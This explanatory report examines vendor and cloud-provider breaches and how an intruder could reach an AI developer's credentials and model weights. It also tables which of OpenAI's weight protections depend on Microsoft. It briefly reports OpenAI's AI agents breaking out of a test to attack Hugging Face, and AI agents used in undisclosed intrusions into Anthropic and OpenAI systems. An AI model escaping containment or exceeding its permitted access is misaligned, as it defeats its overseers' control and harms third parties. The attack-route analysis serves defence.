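The intruder began testing the credentials on 14 November and entered the wiki and bug database the next day, searching the wiki for words such as "secret" and "token" and reading bug tickets about Cloudflare's response to the Okta incident. On 16 November the intruder created an account that looked like an ordinary employee's, as a backup to the Smartsheet account, and on 22 November installed software that kept a connection open. The intruder viewed 120 of the company's 11,904 code repositories and copied 76 to the Atlassian server. Cloudflare could not confirm whether the copied repositories had left its network and assumed that they had.

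On 23 November the intruder added the Smartsheet account to an administrators' group, which set off an automatic alert two minutes later. Staff disabled the account 35 minutes after the alert, and the intruder's last known activity was the following morning. Cloudflare then replaced more than 5,000 credentials, examined 4,893 systems and restarted every machine in its global network. The security firm CrowdStrike investigated independently and found nothing that Cloudflare had missed. Cloudflare believes a government was behind the attack. It saw no sign that the intruder had reached customers' databases or the AI models it hosts.

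At least one of the credentials still worked more than a month after the Okta breach became public. Okta told CRN in a statement for *Cloudflare Discloses 'Limited' Impact From Okta Breach* that on 19 October it had given customers guidance on replacing credentials. Cloudflare accepted the blame. It considers its source code less valuable than that of companies that distribute software, and was more worried about the secrets in the code. An AI developer would have more to lose if its source code were stolen, because the code can show how it trains its models.

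### The theft of Drift's tokens

Companies put Drift's chatbot on their websites to talk to visitors, and many connected it to Salesforce, the service in which they kept customer records and support cases. To make the connection, a company gave Drift an OAuth token. Salesloft therefore held tokens for many companies' Salesforce tenants. The attack had four stages, the first two of which The Hacker News (2025) describes from Salesloft's own findings:

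1. Between March and June 2025 the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a code-hosting service. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated workflows.
2. They entered Drift's AWS environment and took the tokens for its customers' connections.
3. Between about 8 and 18 August they used the tokens to export data from customers' Salesforce tenants.
4. They searched the exported data for AWS access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service.

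The last two stages come from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), in which Google's threat analysts concluded that the attackers mainly wanted credentials. Larsen said Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations", CyberScoop reported, a figure that includes companies the attackers might have reached. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News.

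The attackers also took tokens for Drift Email, which connects to customers' mail. On 9 August they used these tokens to read mail in what Google called a "very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. They could reach only accounts that a company had linked to Drift, and the access did not result from a fault in Google's own systems.

Cloudflare (2025) found that the attackers first entered its Salesforce tenant on 12 August, spent two days learning how its support records worked, and came back on 16 August to count the cases. On 17 August they copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes and deleted the record of the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from other logs. The stolen text would have included any keys customers had pasted into messages, but the attackers did not get files attached to the cases, such as HAR files.

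Cloudflare searched the stolen text for its own secrets and found 104 API tokens belonging to customers. It replaced them all and saw no suspicious activity linked to them. On 9 August, before entering Cloudflare's tenant, the attackers tried a Cloudflare customer's token, which was invalid. Cloudflare thinks they may have found it in data from another Drift customer.

Salesloft cut off Drift's connections to Salesforce on 20 August, but Cloudflare did not learn that it was a victim until 23 August, and it formally notified its customers on 2 September. Some of those customers had probably never heard of Drift, but they had given Cloudflare keys that it stored in Salesforce, and Salesloft held a token that gave access to those keys.

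### Vendor breaches that name AI developers

No AI developer has reported losing model weights through a vendor of this kind. The reported losses are mostly contact details and business records, but some incidents in 2026 exposed credentials.

In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed a breach at Mixpanel, its web analytics provider. The attackers took the names, email addresses, approximate locations and browser details of some users of OpenAI's API. OpenAI said the data contained no conversations, API keys or payment details, and it stopped using Mixpanel, according to a Japanese record of the case, 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう's *OpenAIが利用していた分析業者Mixpanelへの侵入でAPI利用者の氏名やメールアドレスが流出した*.

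In May 2026, OpenAI lost credentials through shared code rather than a help desk. Attackers had tampered with TanStack, a free code library that many programmers use, and two OpenAI employees' devices were affected. According to Reuters' *OpenAI says no user data breached after security issue with open-source library* (2026), the attackers took "limited credential material" from code repositories. OpenAI found no evidence that they had reached its production systems, users' data or intellectual property. It began replacing the certificates that show its apps are genuine, so Mac users had to update their software.

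In April 2026 Anthropic investigated a report that unauthorised people were using its Mythos model through a vendor's environment. Anthropic had restricted the model because of its skill at finding software flaws. The company had found no compromise of its own systems at that point, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a contractor's employee had helped the group get in. The group guessed the model's online address from naming patterns that had leaked in a breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The thieves allegedly took about 4 terabytes from Mercor, and Meta paused its contracts with the company. The group could send requests to Mythos, which is different from having a copy of its weights.

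Later in the year Cathedral, an AI security start-up, entered Anthropic's sales, human resources and IT systems through flaws in third-party business software. It was taking part in Anthropic's programme that rewards researchers for finding flaws, but Anthropic accused it of breaking the rules by not disclosing everything it had done. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's AI agents saw meeting transcripts, salary information and messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. Anthropic said that it had shut off the access the same day and that Cathedral had not accessed source code or weights. Its statement, as TechRadar gives it, does not mention passwords or keys, which staff sometimes post in chat messages.

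In September 2026, researchers also entered OpenAI's internal systems in under 72 hours. They combined a flaw in a forum with a weakness in OpenAI's single sign-on, according to Jungco (2026) in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours*. A minor website can matter to security if it shares a login with more important systems.

The breach at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for other businesses, comes closest to the Okta pattern. Fireworks found on 6 October 2026 that someone had used its internal credentials without permission. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) explains that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area containing agent traces, which are detailed recordings of what coding agents had done. The traces still contained credentials, and their theft led to a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent,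 in Cursor's extension store. This could have harmed people who used Claude Code, although Anthropic itself was not breached. *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the same incident exposed chats with the AI assistant of Notion, an office-software company.

### What customers can do

The easiest measure is to remove secrets from a file before sending it. Okta recommends this for HAR files, and Cloudflare released a free tool for it after the Okta breach (*This Week in NET*, 2023). Ending the session right after recording it should also help, if the service then rejects the old token. A vendor's instruction to remove secrets isn't enough, because the person uploading the file is usually in a hurry to fix another problem. A developer could build an automated check into the upload.

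A customer can search its old support cases for secrets it has already sent. After the Drift theft, Google advised searching Salesforce for words such as "password" and "secret", and for "AKIA", the letters that identify long-term AWS access keys.

Customers can also tie sessions to a network or device, so a stolen token is less useful elsewhere. Okta added an option that makes administrators sign in again if their session moves to a different network operator, though an attacker who connects through the same operator might still get past it. BeyondTrust's rule that administrators must use a managed device was stricter, but it did not cover the API, so customers need to test API access too. Okta also began limiting administrators' sessions by default to 12 hours in total and 15 minutes without activity. Neither limit would necessarily have stopped the intruder at BeyondTrust, who acted within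 half an hour, perhaps while the administrator was still working.

A connected app needs narrow permissions, because no employee is there to notice when someone misuses its token. Cloudflare recommends accepting a vendor's connections only from expected internet addresses. This could have stopped attackers from using a stolen Drift token from their own servers, but not from inside Drift's environment. David adds that customers should practise cutting a vendor off quickly.

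A developer also needs an inventory of the credentials each vendor holds or could reach, and what each one gives access to. If nobody can say what a credential is for, the safest course is to cancel it and see what stops working. In 2023 Cloudflare left four such credentials active. After the Drift theft, it disconnected every outside service from Salesforce, issued new secrets and began replacing them weekly. It also advised companies to replace any credentials they had shared with any other vendor in support cases.

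A customer should not wait for a vendor to notify it directly, whatever the contract says about notification. On 20 October 2023, Okta said the breach had not affected the Okta environments or support tickets of customers it had not contacted. Almost six weeks later, it told nearly all of those customers that the intruder had the names and email addresses of their support users.

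## How far a provider intrusion could reach into a developer's secrets and weights

An intruder whom a cloud provider mistakes for one of a developer's employees can open whatever that employee can open, and can then look for credentials that open more. Storm-0558 got only as far as mailboxes. Whether a similar intruder could go on to reach model weights depends on what the accounts may do, where the developer keeps its secrets, and whether any barrier on the way works without the provider's identity service. There is no public case of an intruder completing the whole route at a frontier developer, but intruders completed most of it in a 2026 attack on another Microsoft customer, and OpenAI has described some of the defences an intruder would meet.

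### From staff accounts to cloud storage

On 18 May, Microsoft (2026) described how a group it calls Storm-2949 stole data from one unnamed organisation. The group broke into the customer's accounts, not into Microsoft, so the case shows what can follow once an attacker signs in through Entra ID as a member of staff.

Microsoft believes that the attackers tricked employees into approving sign-in prompts during a password reset, perhaps by posing as IT support. They then registered their own device as the second factor, which locked out the real users. The victims included IT staff and senior leaders. From there the attackers worked through the organisation's systems, partly in parallel:

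1. They searched the directory for people with useful roles and took over three more accounts. They also tried to add their own credential to an application, so that they could return without any user's account, but they lacked the permission.
2. They opened files in OneDrive and SharePoint, looking first for documents on remote access to the company's network. In one case they downloaded thousands of files in a single action. They did the same from every account they held, probably because each employee could open different folders.
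3. They tried to reach a web application that held sensitive data and failed, probably because of network restrictions. One of their accounts was an owner of an Azure key vault. Within four minutes they had changed its access settings and read dozens of secrets, one of which probably opened the application.
4. They changed network rules so that a database server and several storage accounts would accept connections from their own addresses. They also obtained the storage accounts' keys and downloaded large volumes of data over several days.
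5. They created an administrator account on one virtual machine and ran commands on others, mainly to find more credentials. From one machine they tried to read the key vault with the machine's own identity, but that identity lacked the permission.

The storage downloads matter most for AI developers because they keep checkpoints and finished models in the same kind of account. An intruder who could forge tokens could choose whom to impersonate without having to trick anyone. The rest of the attack would look much the same.

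Two of the attackers' attempts failed because they lacked a permission, which is good evidence that narrow roles still help after an attacker gets in. Network restrictions helped less. They probably kept the attackers away from the main application at first, but the stolen accounts had roles that let the attackers change the network rules on the database server and the storage accounts.

Microsoft, which sells the Defender security software, says Defender raised multiple alerts during the attack. It does not say when the organisation acted on them, and the downloads still went on for days.

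Other attackers have automated the early part of this route. In September, Microsoft (2026) reported a series of intrusions since May in which attackers added their own sign-in methods to stolen accounts, then collected email and downloaded files from SharePoint and OneDrive. A developer should assume that an intruder who can sign in as a user will quickly copy that user's mail and documents, including any passwords or keys in them.

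### What protected OpenAI's weights in 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes the systems the company was using to train its models in June of that year. OpenAI ran them on Azure and treated unreleased weights as the most important thing to protect. The description is now out of date because OpenAI has added other cloud providers and changed its research systems.

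Under this design, a researcher who wanted to read a file of unreleased weights had to get through several checks:

- Entra ID confirmed the researcher's identity and looked for signs of an unusual login. A virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection, led into the research systems.
- The researcher then asked for access through AccessManager, a service that OpenAI built. More than one person had to approve a request for storage that held weights, and the access expired after a set period unless someone renewed it.
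- OpenAI connected the storage to its own environment by a private link, to reduce its exposure to the internet. Azure also had to confirm the researcher's identity and permissions.
- The research network blocked all outgoing traffic except to destinations on an approved list, which would make it harder to send a copy elsewhere.

OpenAI set rules in Kubernetes, a system for distributing work across many machines, to limit what each program could do and which networks it could reach. It ran some riskier tasks inside gVisor, which isolates them further. It kept credentials in key management services and required several people to approve changes to the code that set up its infrastructure. An automated process reapplied the expected settings whenever that infrastructure changed, usually several times a day. OpenAI also used GPT-4 to suggest narrower access roles to staff who might otherwise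 have asked for broad ones, and people checked the suggestions.

These were good defences, but OpenAI said its protections for weights "may include" them, so they may not all have applied everywhere. It also allowed exceptions when research required them, with other controls to compensate. It deliberately withheld the details of its monitoring.

### Which of these controls depended on Microsoft

OpenAI said that AccessManager reduced the risk from insiders and stolen employee accounts, but it did not discuss what would happen if Entra ID or Azure were itself compromised. The judgements in the table are inferences from OpenAI's description and assume that it had no undisclosed protections.

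| OpenAI's control in 2024 | If an intruder could forge Entra ID tokens | If an intruder controlled Azure's control plane |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-in checks in Entra ID | Fail, because a forger never signs in | Fail, because the intruder doesn't need a researcher's login |
| Azure's permission check on weight storage | Fails if the token names someone with access | Fails, because the intruder can grant access |
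| Approval by several people | Holds only if approvers can prove who they are without Entra ID | Probably fails |
| Access that expires | Partly holds, since fewer people have access at any time | Fails |
| Private link to weight storage | Holds unless the impersonated person can change network settings | Fails |
| Approved list of outbound destinations | Holds for copies that leave through the research network | Unclear; depends on where OpenAI enforced it |
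| Kubernetes permissions | Unclear; depends on how Kubernetes identified its administrators | Probably fail |
| Automatic return to expected settings | Reverses some changes, but perhaps hours later | The same, unless the intruder also alters the automation |
| Monitoring | Could help if staff can recognise a false identity | Could help if the logs come from outside Azure |

The private link and the outbound list would be the clearest obstacles for someone with forged tokens, because both restrict where traffic can come from or go, whoever the user appears to be. Storm-0558 could use its tokens from rented servers because Exchange Online accepts connections from the internet. With a token for OpenAI's weight storage, the same group would also have needed a way into OpenAI's network. It could have looked for an administrator with the right to change the storage account's network rules, as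 Storm-2949 did. The number of people at OpenAI who had that right in 2024 is not public.

Approval by several people depends partly on Microsoft, because although OpenAI wrote AccessManager and its own staff make the decisions, those decisions have to take effect in Azure. If AccessManager granted access by adding a role, an intruder who could add roles directly would not need anyone's approval. If approvers signed in to AccessManager through Entra ID, an intruder might also be able to approve a request by impersonating two of them. OpenAI said that Entra ID was connected to its internal systems for checking identities and permissions, which makes such a sign-in possible but doesn't establish it.

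Expiring access would have given some protection. The accounts that Storm-2949 stole already had powerful roles, whereas most accounts at OpenAI would have had no current access to weights. A forger could get around this by finding out which accounts had access. The flaw that Dirk-jan Mollema reported in 2025 would have helped, because it let an outsider read a tenant's directory without leaving a trace.

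Automatically restoring the expected settings could be too slow, because the process ran several times a day and Storm-2949 emptied a key vault of dozens of secrets in four minutes.

An intruder in Azure's control plane, or in the software that runs the storage service, would get past most of the defences in OpenAI's 2024 description. The defence most likely to hold is a second layer of encryption, which that description does not include but Microsoft mentioned in its 2025 article on OpenAI's use of Azure storage. If OpenAI keeps the keys to that layer outside Azure, a thief who copies the files could not use them. But the machines that train or run the model must have the keys or receive the decrypted weights, so an intruder who controls those machines might get both the keys and the weights.

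### What OpenAI has changed since

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a later version of the research systems. OpenAI published it on 18 August, after its own AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked the model-sharing company Hugging Face. OpenAI was therefore mainly trying to contain its own models, but some of the changes would also hinder an intruder from outside:

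- stronger isolation for programs that run code written by models or other untrusted code
- network controls designed so that one compromised program or supporting service does not, by itself, open a way to the internet or to other internal networks
- the removal of potentially vulnerable shared services
- fewer permanent privileges, and better collection and monitoring of security logs

The second item would matter if "supporting service" included the identity service, but OpenAI does not define the term. The work was also unfinished in August. OpenAI applied the strictest safeguards to work on its Astra models and other cyber-related models, and many tasks remained paused until it could move them to the new environments.

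An OpenAI advert for a security engineer describes "multi-cloud infrastructure" and lists the routes to model weights among the things its security team protects. With work spread across providers, a failure in Azure's control plane would not automatically reach machines at Oracle or Amazon, but a shared sign-in could link them. According to its security terms for business customers, OpenAI uses single sign-on for the outside services involved in running its products and requires a second factor at its identity provider. The terms do not name that provider. If it is Entra ID, someone who can forge its tokens might be able to enter OpenAI's accounts at several suppliers without needing the second factor.

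There is little outside evidence about how well these defences work. OpenAI said in 2024 that a leading security consultancy had tested its research environment, but it did not publish the results. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3 on the research organisation RAND's five-level security scale. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report. Even if the report is right, a single grade can't show whether the weak points are in the developers' own systems or at their providers.

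### An intruder who came through the cloud provider

The closest public case to a provider intrusion at an AI company is the second breach of Fireworks AI in October 2026. Fireworks, which is not a frontier developer, kept research and development machines with an outside cloud provider that the reports do not name. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that attackers broke into the provider on 23 October. The next day they used that access to reach Fireworks' development machines and ran their own program there, which exposed more customer data.

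The Fireworks AI breach involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data, according to a person cited in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks included model weights among the compromised data, and Seyfferth's *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (2026) also lists them.

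This is the closest publicly known case to a theft of weights through a cloud provider, but the reports do not identify whose weights the attackers reached or confirm that they copied them. Fireworks specialises in open models, whose weights anyone can download, so some of the files may not have been secret, but others probably were. Fireworks said that the earlier October breach had affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers*, and an incomplete model is more likely to be a customer's own work in progress. It is also unclear how the attackers got from the provider to the machines. They could have used the provider's management tools, the software underneath the machines, or a credential they found on the way.

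Fireworks reported more damage over time, as Okta and Microsoft had. After the first breach, it said it had found no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets, but it withdrew that statement in November. It noticed the second breach on the day it happened, according to Inc. Russia. Greig reports that Fireworks warned the office-software company Notion only on 6 November, 13 days later, that attackers might have accessed customer data.

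The case is relevant to frontier developers because they also rent machines from smaller cloud companies. It does not show what an intruder at Microsoft, Google or Amazon could do, because those companies may separate their own systems from customers' machines much better than Fireworks's provider did.

### What each kind of access could open

The table lists four kinds of access an intruder might gain at a provider. "Documented" means attackers have used this kind of access to reach this kind of data at some organisation, though not necessarily an AI developer. "Plausible" means the systems would allow it, but no public case confirms it. "Unknown" means the public evidence doesn't support a judgement. The last column covers weights and secrets.

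| Intruder's access | Mail | Secrets | Stored weights | Weights in memory | Control that would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's email or support files | Documented for messages exchanged with the provider | Documented | Plausible if a stolen secret opens the storage | Plausible if a stolen secret opens a machine | Never sending lasting secrets, and cancelling any already sent |
| Forged token | Documented | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | A check that does not rely on the identity service, such as a separately held decryption key |
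| Control plane | Unknown | Documented through a customer's accounts | Plausible; documented for other files through a customer's accounts | Plausible | Decryption keys that the provider's administrators cannot use |
| Physical host | Unknown | Plausible | Plausible | Plausible | Confidential computing, with attestation before the machine receives keys |

The routes to mail and secrets with the best evidence are reading the provider's correspondence and forging a token, both of which intruders have done at Microsoft. The evidence for control-plane access comes from Storm-2949, which used one customer's own administrators. An intruder inside the provider's management service could have wider powers, but no public report describes one using them to take customers' files.

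A forged token could plausibly reach stored weights, but neither of the two best sources shows an attacker doing so. Storm-0558 had a real signing key, but nobody has shown that Azure's storage service would have accepted its tokens. Mollema's flaw could have opened a company's Azure subscriptions, though no known attack used it. An intruder who combined such a flaw with Storm-2949's steps would have had a complete route from outside the tenant to files in storage, but would still have had to get past any encryption that the developer controlled.

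The controls in the last column protect mail less well. Exchange Online must be able to open messages to search and display them, so an intruder whom the service accepts as the recipient can generally read them. Staff could encrypt sensitive messages themselves, but at a company where hundreds of researchers email each other all day, it is probably more realistic to keep the most sensitive subjects out of ordinary mail.

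Unlike the other routes, access to the physical host, or to the software that divides it into rented machines, requires no identity in the developer's tenant and may let an intruder read the weights straight from memory. The machine may also hold credentials for the storage it loaded the weights from. Developers usually spread large models across many processors, so an intruder on one host might get only part of a model and would need more hosts or a working storage credential to get the rest.

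OpenAI seems to have been aware of this problem. Its *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), published a month before the description of its research systems, called for six measures to add to existing security controls. They included trusted computing for AI processors and better isolation of networks and tenants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"*. Since OpenAI was still calling for trusted computing in May 2024, anyone who controlled the hardware beneath its rented machines could probably have read the weights on them at that time.

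## The Cyber Safety Review Board's findings and what Microsoft changed

An AI developer can narrow its staff's permissions and encrypt its own files, but only the cloud provider can change how it signs tokens and guards its signing keys. After the Storm-0558 intrusion of 2023, the Cyber Safety Review Board examined how well Microsoft had handled both. The Board finished its report on 20 March 2024, and the Department of Homeland Security published it on 2 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. The twelve members who took part were eight federal officials, from bodies such as the National Security Agency and the FBI, and four people from outside government.

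The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and "should never have occurred". It also found that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate and needed an overhaul.

### Why the Board blamed Microsoft's culture

The Board criticized Microsoft for making a series of avoidable errors, relying on a customer to notice the theft, and lacking controls that other cloud providers had. In 2021, Microsoft had also let an engineer from a newly acquired company connect a compromised laptop to its network. The Board also cited Microsoft's later conduct in leaving a mistaken explanation of the theft uncorrected for months, and the separate Midnight Blizzard intrusion that Microsoft later disclosed. It held Microsoft to the highest standards because so many governments and companies depend on its products.

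According to the Board, the stolen 2016 key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing its consumer keys by hand, finished the move to automatic replacement, or set up alerts about old keys. Without the error that let a consumer key open company mail, the group could not have used the key to reach the State and Commerce Departments. Microsoft might also have caught the group without State's help if it had looked for tokens that its own systems could not have produced.

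The Board's verdict on Microsoft's culture is harder to prove than the individual errors. The Board accepted that any one of the failings might be understandable, but thought that together they showed weak controls and governance. Its best evidence is that Microsoft stopped replacing consumer keys in 2021 after an outage. Microsoft had a good reason to avoid another outage, but it left the old keys in place and did not prioritize an automatic replacement system.

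The Board also criticized Microsoft's handling of errors in its September 2023 account of the theft. Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material". The Board disagreed, because customers needed accurate information to judge their own risk.

The Board contrasted these choices with a 2002 email in which Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chief software architect, told all staff to choose security over new features when the two conflicted. It recommended that Microsoft's chief executive and directors publish a plan for reform with specific dates and hold senior officers to it. It also asked them to consider prioritizing security work over new cloud features until security had improved substantially.

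Some commentators thought the Board had been fair or even gentle. Shostack + Friends Blog's *CSRB Report on Microsoft* called the report a "well-earned rebuke" and said the Board had given Microsoft the benefit of the doubt. Duo, which sells sign-in security, argued that most of the underlying problems were neither unique to Microsoft nor simple to fix. That is probably true of large identity services in general, but it does less to excuse Microsoft for lacking particular controls that its competitors had.

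### What other providers did differently

Google rebuilt its identity system after the 2009 Operation Aurora attacks. It now relies as much as possible on "stateful" tokens, which Google records in a database with a unique identifier when it issues them. Google checks that record when a token is used, so a forged token fails even if its signature is valid. Google also replaces keys automatically where it can, and it shortened the life of tokens that its services check by signature alone.

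AWS's usual method for signing requests avoids bearer tokens. Each user or role has a unique secret key, which the user's software never sends. The software derives a narrower key from it and uses that to sign each request. The signature authorises only that action, so someone who intercepts the request can at most repeat the same action. Oracle gives every customer's tenant its own pair of keys, which the customer uses to sign requests.

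The Board identified eight practices from what the large providers told it. Each was already in use at at least one major provider, and the Board judged that each would have helped prevent, limit or detect the 2023 intrusion.

| Practice | How it limits an intruder | Microsoft at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Recording every token issued | Services reject tokens that the provider never issued | Accepted tokens it had not issued |
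| Replacing keys often and automatically | A stolen key soon stops working | Stopped replacing consumer keys in 2021 |
| Separate keys for each customer | A stolen key opens one tenant | One key covered all consumers and, because of the flaw, companies too |
| Tying tokens to a session or request | A copied token fails elsewhere | A copied token worked for anyone |
| One shared set of code for checking tokens | No service forgets a check | Different systems used different code |
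| Isolated key storage | A key is harder to copy | Protected the consumer keys insufficiently |
| Linking related tokens in logs | Investigators can follow an intruder from one sign-in | Customers' logs did not show the links |
| Adding private data to genuine tokens | A forged token without it raises an alarm | No such alarm caught the forgeries |

Tying a token to a session stops a thief who copies it from an employee's laptop, but it might not stop someone with the signing key, who could make a new token tied to their own session. Private data in a token helps only until a thief notices and copies it. The Board also noted that an outside application can't use the provider's record of issued tokens. A company that uses Entra ID to sign in to another firm's service would therefore still depend on the signature and the other checks in that service.

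The Board's report cites meetings with Google, AWS and Oracle, all competitors of Microsoft, for its descriptions of their controls and does not describe any tests of those controls. CRN's *Microsoft Slammed By U.S. Board Over Cloud Email Breach* similarly says that Microsoft's regular critics may be biased as competitors but are not necessarily wrong. The evidence that Microsoft lacked these controls is strong because the intrusion exposed their absence and Microsoft answered the Board's questions, but the evidence that the other providers' controls would stop the same attackers is weaker.

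### What the Board wanted on logs, disclosure and warnings

The report makes 25 recommendations, some for Microsoft alone and others for all cloud providers or the US government.

The Board asked providers to log every access to their signing keys and the systems that hold them. Providers should keep these logs for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires, or ten years for the most valuable kinds. They should also give customers logs of all access to their business data, including access by the provider itself, at no extra charge, and keep those logs for at least six months. Records of the provider's access would be especially important to an AI developer, because an intruder who used that access to read its files might not appear in the developer's sign-in records.

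The Board asked providers to tell the US government about any suspected attack on their systems by a foreign state, even where no law requires it. It also asked them to tell customers both what they know and what they don't yet know, and to correct significant errors promptly. Finally, it asked them to issue a CVE for every flaw they find, including cloud flaws they can fix without any action by customers.

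Warnings to victims went badly in 2023, partly because people mistook them for spam. When the group broke into the personal accounts of government employees, Microsoft at first could not legally give the employees' names to their agencies, and suggested that the government get a warrant. The Board proposed a phone alert for serious cases, modelled on the "amber alerts" that US authorities send when a child is abducted. It also recommended that providers check that victims have received a warning and tell them what to do next.

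The Board also found that the government's security requirements, including FedRAMP's, did not consistently include sound handling of keys and tokens. FedRAMP is the programme through which US agencies approve cloud services, so a provider's past government approval is not strong evidence that its signing keys are safe.

### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft began its reform programme before the Board had finished its review. It announced the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, four months after disclosing the Storm-0558 intrusion. According to SecurityWeek, Microsoft's security chief, Charlie Bell, set out early plans to use AI to help find weaknesses in the company's designs, write more software in languages that prevent common memory errors, and automatically apply 99 security settings across its internal tenants.

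The last of these plans addressed the kind of weakness that Midnight Blizzard exploited in an old test tenant later that month. The Board knew about the initiative but was troubled that this intrusion came so soon after the first. It wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to oversee the work directly.

In May 2024 Microsoft expanded the initiative to six "pillars", according to an article it wrote for a Philippine newspaper, BusinessWorld's *A commitment to a safer future for the Philippines*:

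- protecting identities and secrets, including signing keys
- protecting tenants and isolating the systems that serve customers
- protecting networks
- protecting the systems on which engineers build and release software
- monitoring for threats and detecting them
- responding to flaws and incidents faster

Microsoft (2024) also published a table that month matching its actions to the Board's recommendations. In it, Microsoft commits to replacing signing keys automatically, storing them in protected hardware, dividing them more finely and checking all identity tokens against stored records. These actions cover several of the eight practices. The table lists no specific action for tying tokens to a session or for linking related tokens in customers' logs, though Microsoft may have worked on both elsewhere. It also doesn't mention giving security work priority over new features.

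According to the same table, the pay of Microsoft's senior leadership team would depend partly on progress towards the company's security plans and milestones. The table does not show how much of their pay was at stake or who would judge the progress. Microsoft said that by April 2025 every employee had a security goal tied directly to performance reviews. This gives staff a reason to meet the milestones, but Microsoft chooses them, so how much the incentive improves security depends on which milestones it picks.

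### What Microsoft reports having done

Microsoft has published four progress reports. The figures below come mainly from its own summaries, though some of those for September 2024 are from Dark Reading's *Microsoft Trims Cloud Cyberattack Surface in Security Push*. The full reports are longer, so a dash does not mean Microsoft had nothing to report.

| Measure | September 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
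|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing keys | Keys for Entra ID and personal accounts in protected hardware and isolated parts of Windows, with automatic replacement | Signing service for personal accounts moved to confidential computing; Entra ID's move under way | About 95% of Entra ID's signing machines moved | – |
| Unused tenants removed | 5.75 million | 6.3 million in total | 560,000 more | – |
| Unused applications removed | 730,000 | – | 83,000 more | 1.4 million |
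| Entra ID tokens for Microsoft's applications checked by standard code | – | 90% | More than 94% | – |
| Phishing-resistant sign-in | – | 92% of employees' productivity accounts | 99.6% of employees and devices | 99.97% of user/device pairs |
| Credentials isolated between tenants and other boundaries | – | About 94% | About 98% | 98.7% |
| Objectives | – | Of 28, 5 nearing completion and 11 with significant progress | Of 28, 5 nearing completion and 12 with significant progress | 3 at target, 3 nearing completion and 12 with significant progress |

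#### Whether the reports count the same things

The totals for objectives are hard to compare across reports. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) used the same categories and total, 28, as the April report. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) added a category for objectives that had reached their "target state", and its summary gives no total. If there were still 28, ten had not yet made what Microsoft calls significant progress, more than two years after the expansion.

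The list may have changed. A Microsoft web page tracking progress as of November 2025 lists 29 objectives, not 28, and says that objectives "might shift over time". One of them, on preparing certificates for quantum computers, had reached only early planning and some pilots.

Progress between November 2025 and July 2026 was modest by the published counts, with the number of objectives in the top categories rising from 17 to 18. Several may have advanced within those categories, and the three at target were probably among the five that had been nearing completion. Microsoft's summary does not name them, so it is unclear whether any of them concerns signing keys or tenant isolation.

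Microsoft also changed the unit it used to measure sign-in protection, from accounts to employees and devices and then to user/device pairs. The rise from 92% to 99.97% therefore combines different measures, though Microsoft almost certainly did extend the protection. At the latest figure, 30 of every 100,000 pairs still lack it, and an attacker needs only one with useful access.

The July figure of 1.4 million unused applications is much higher than expected from the earlier figures. Microsoft may have removed several hundred thousand more in between, or it may have started counting applications that it previously left out.

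#### Keys and tokens

The changes to signing keys are the most relevant to Storm-0558. A hardware security module signs data with a key without releasing the key, so a snapshot of a crashed server's memory cannot contain it, and stealing an engineer's password does not give a thief a copy. An intruder who took control of the signing service could still use it to sign a false token, which is presumably one reason Microsoft is moving that service to confidential computing.

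Microsoft says these improvements help block the methods it suspects the group used in 2023. They would help against many methods, but Microsoft has never established how the group got the key, so it can't show that the improvements would have stopped the theft.

Progress on separating customers' keys is less clear. The Board wanted providers to tie keys to individual customers, so that one stolen key would not expose them all. Microsoft's web page reports "Partitioning implemented for many key types. Scope limited for sensitive keys." This could mean that each sensitive key now covers only a few customers, or that Microsoft has divided only a few of the sensitive keys. An AI developer that shares a signing key with other tenants would be safer in the first case but could remain exposed in the second.

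#### Logs and disclosure

Microsoft set itself the goal of keeping all its security logs for at least two years and giving customers six months of "appropriate logs". The Board had asked more broadly for logs of all access to customers' business data. It also wanted logs for signing keys kept longer than Microsoft's two-year minimum, which could matter in a case like Storm-0558. The group was inside Microsoft's network from April to August 2021, but Microsoft did not discover the stolen key until late June 2023. If Microsoft had deleted logs after exactly two years, it would have lost those for the first part of the intrusion. The Board's rule would have preserved them all, provided that a key counts as in use for as long as services accept it.

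By November 2025, more than 72% of Microsoft's services fully complied with its standard log format, and six of seven major log categories met its minimum retention standards. Microsoft also reported fixing 72% of high-severity cloud flaws within its target time, compared with 73% in April. It had applied the target to more flaws since then, so its performance may have improved despite the similar figures.

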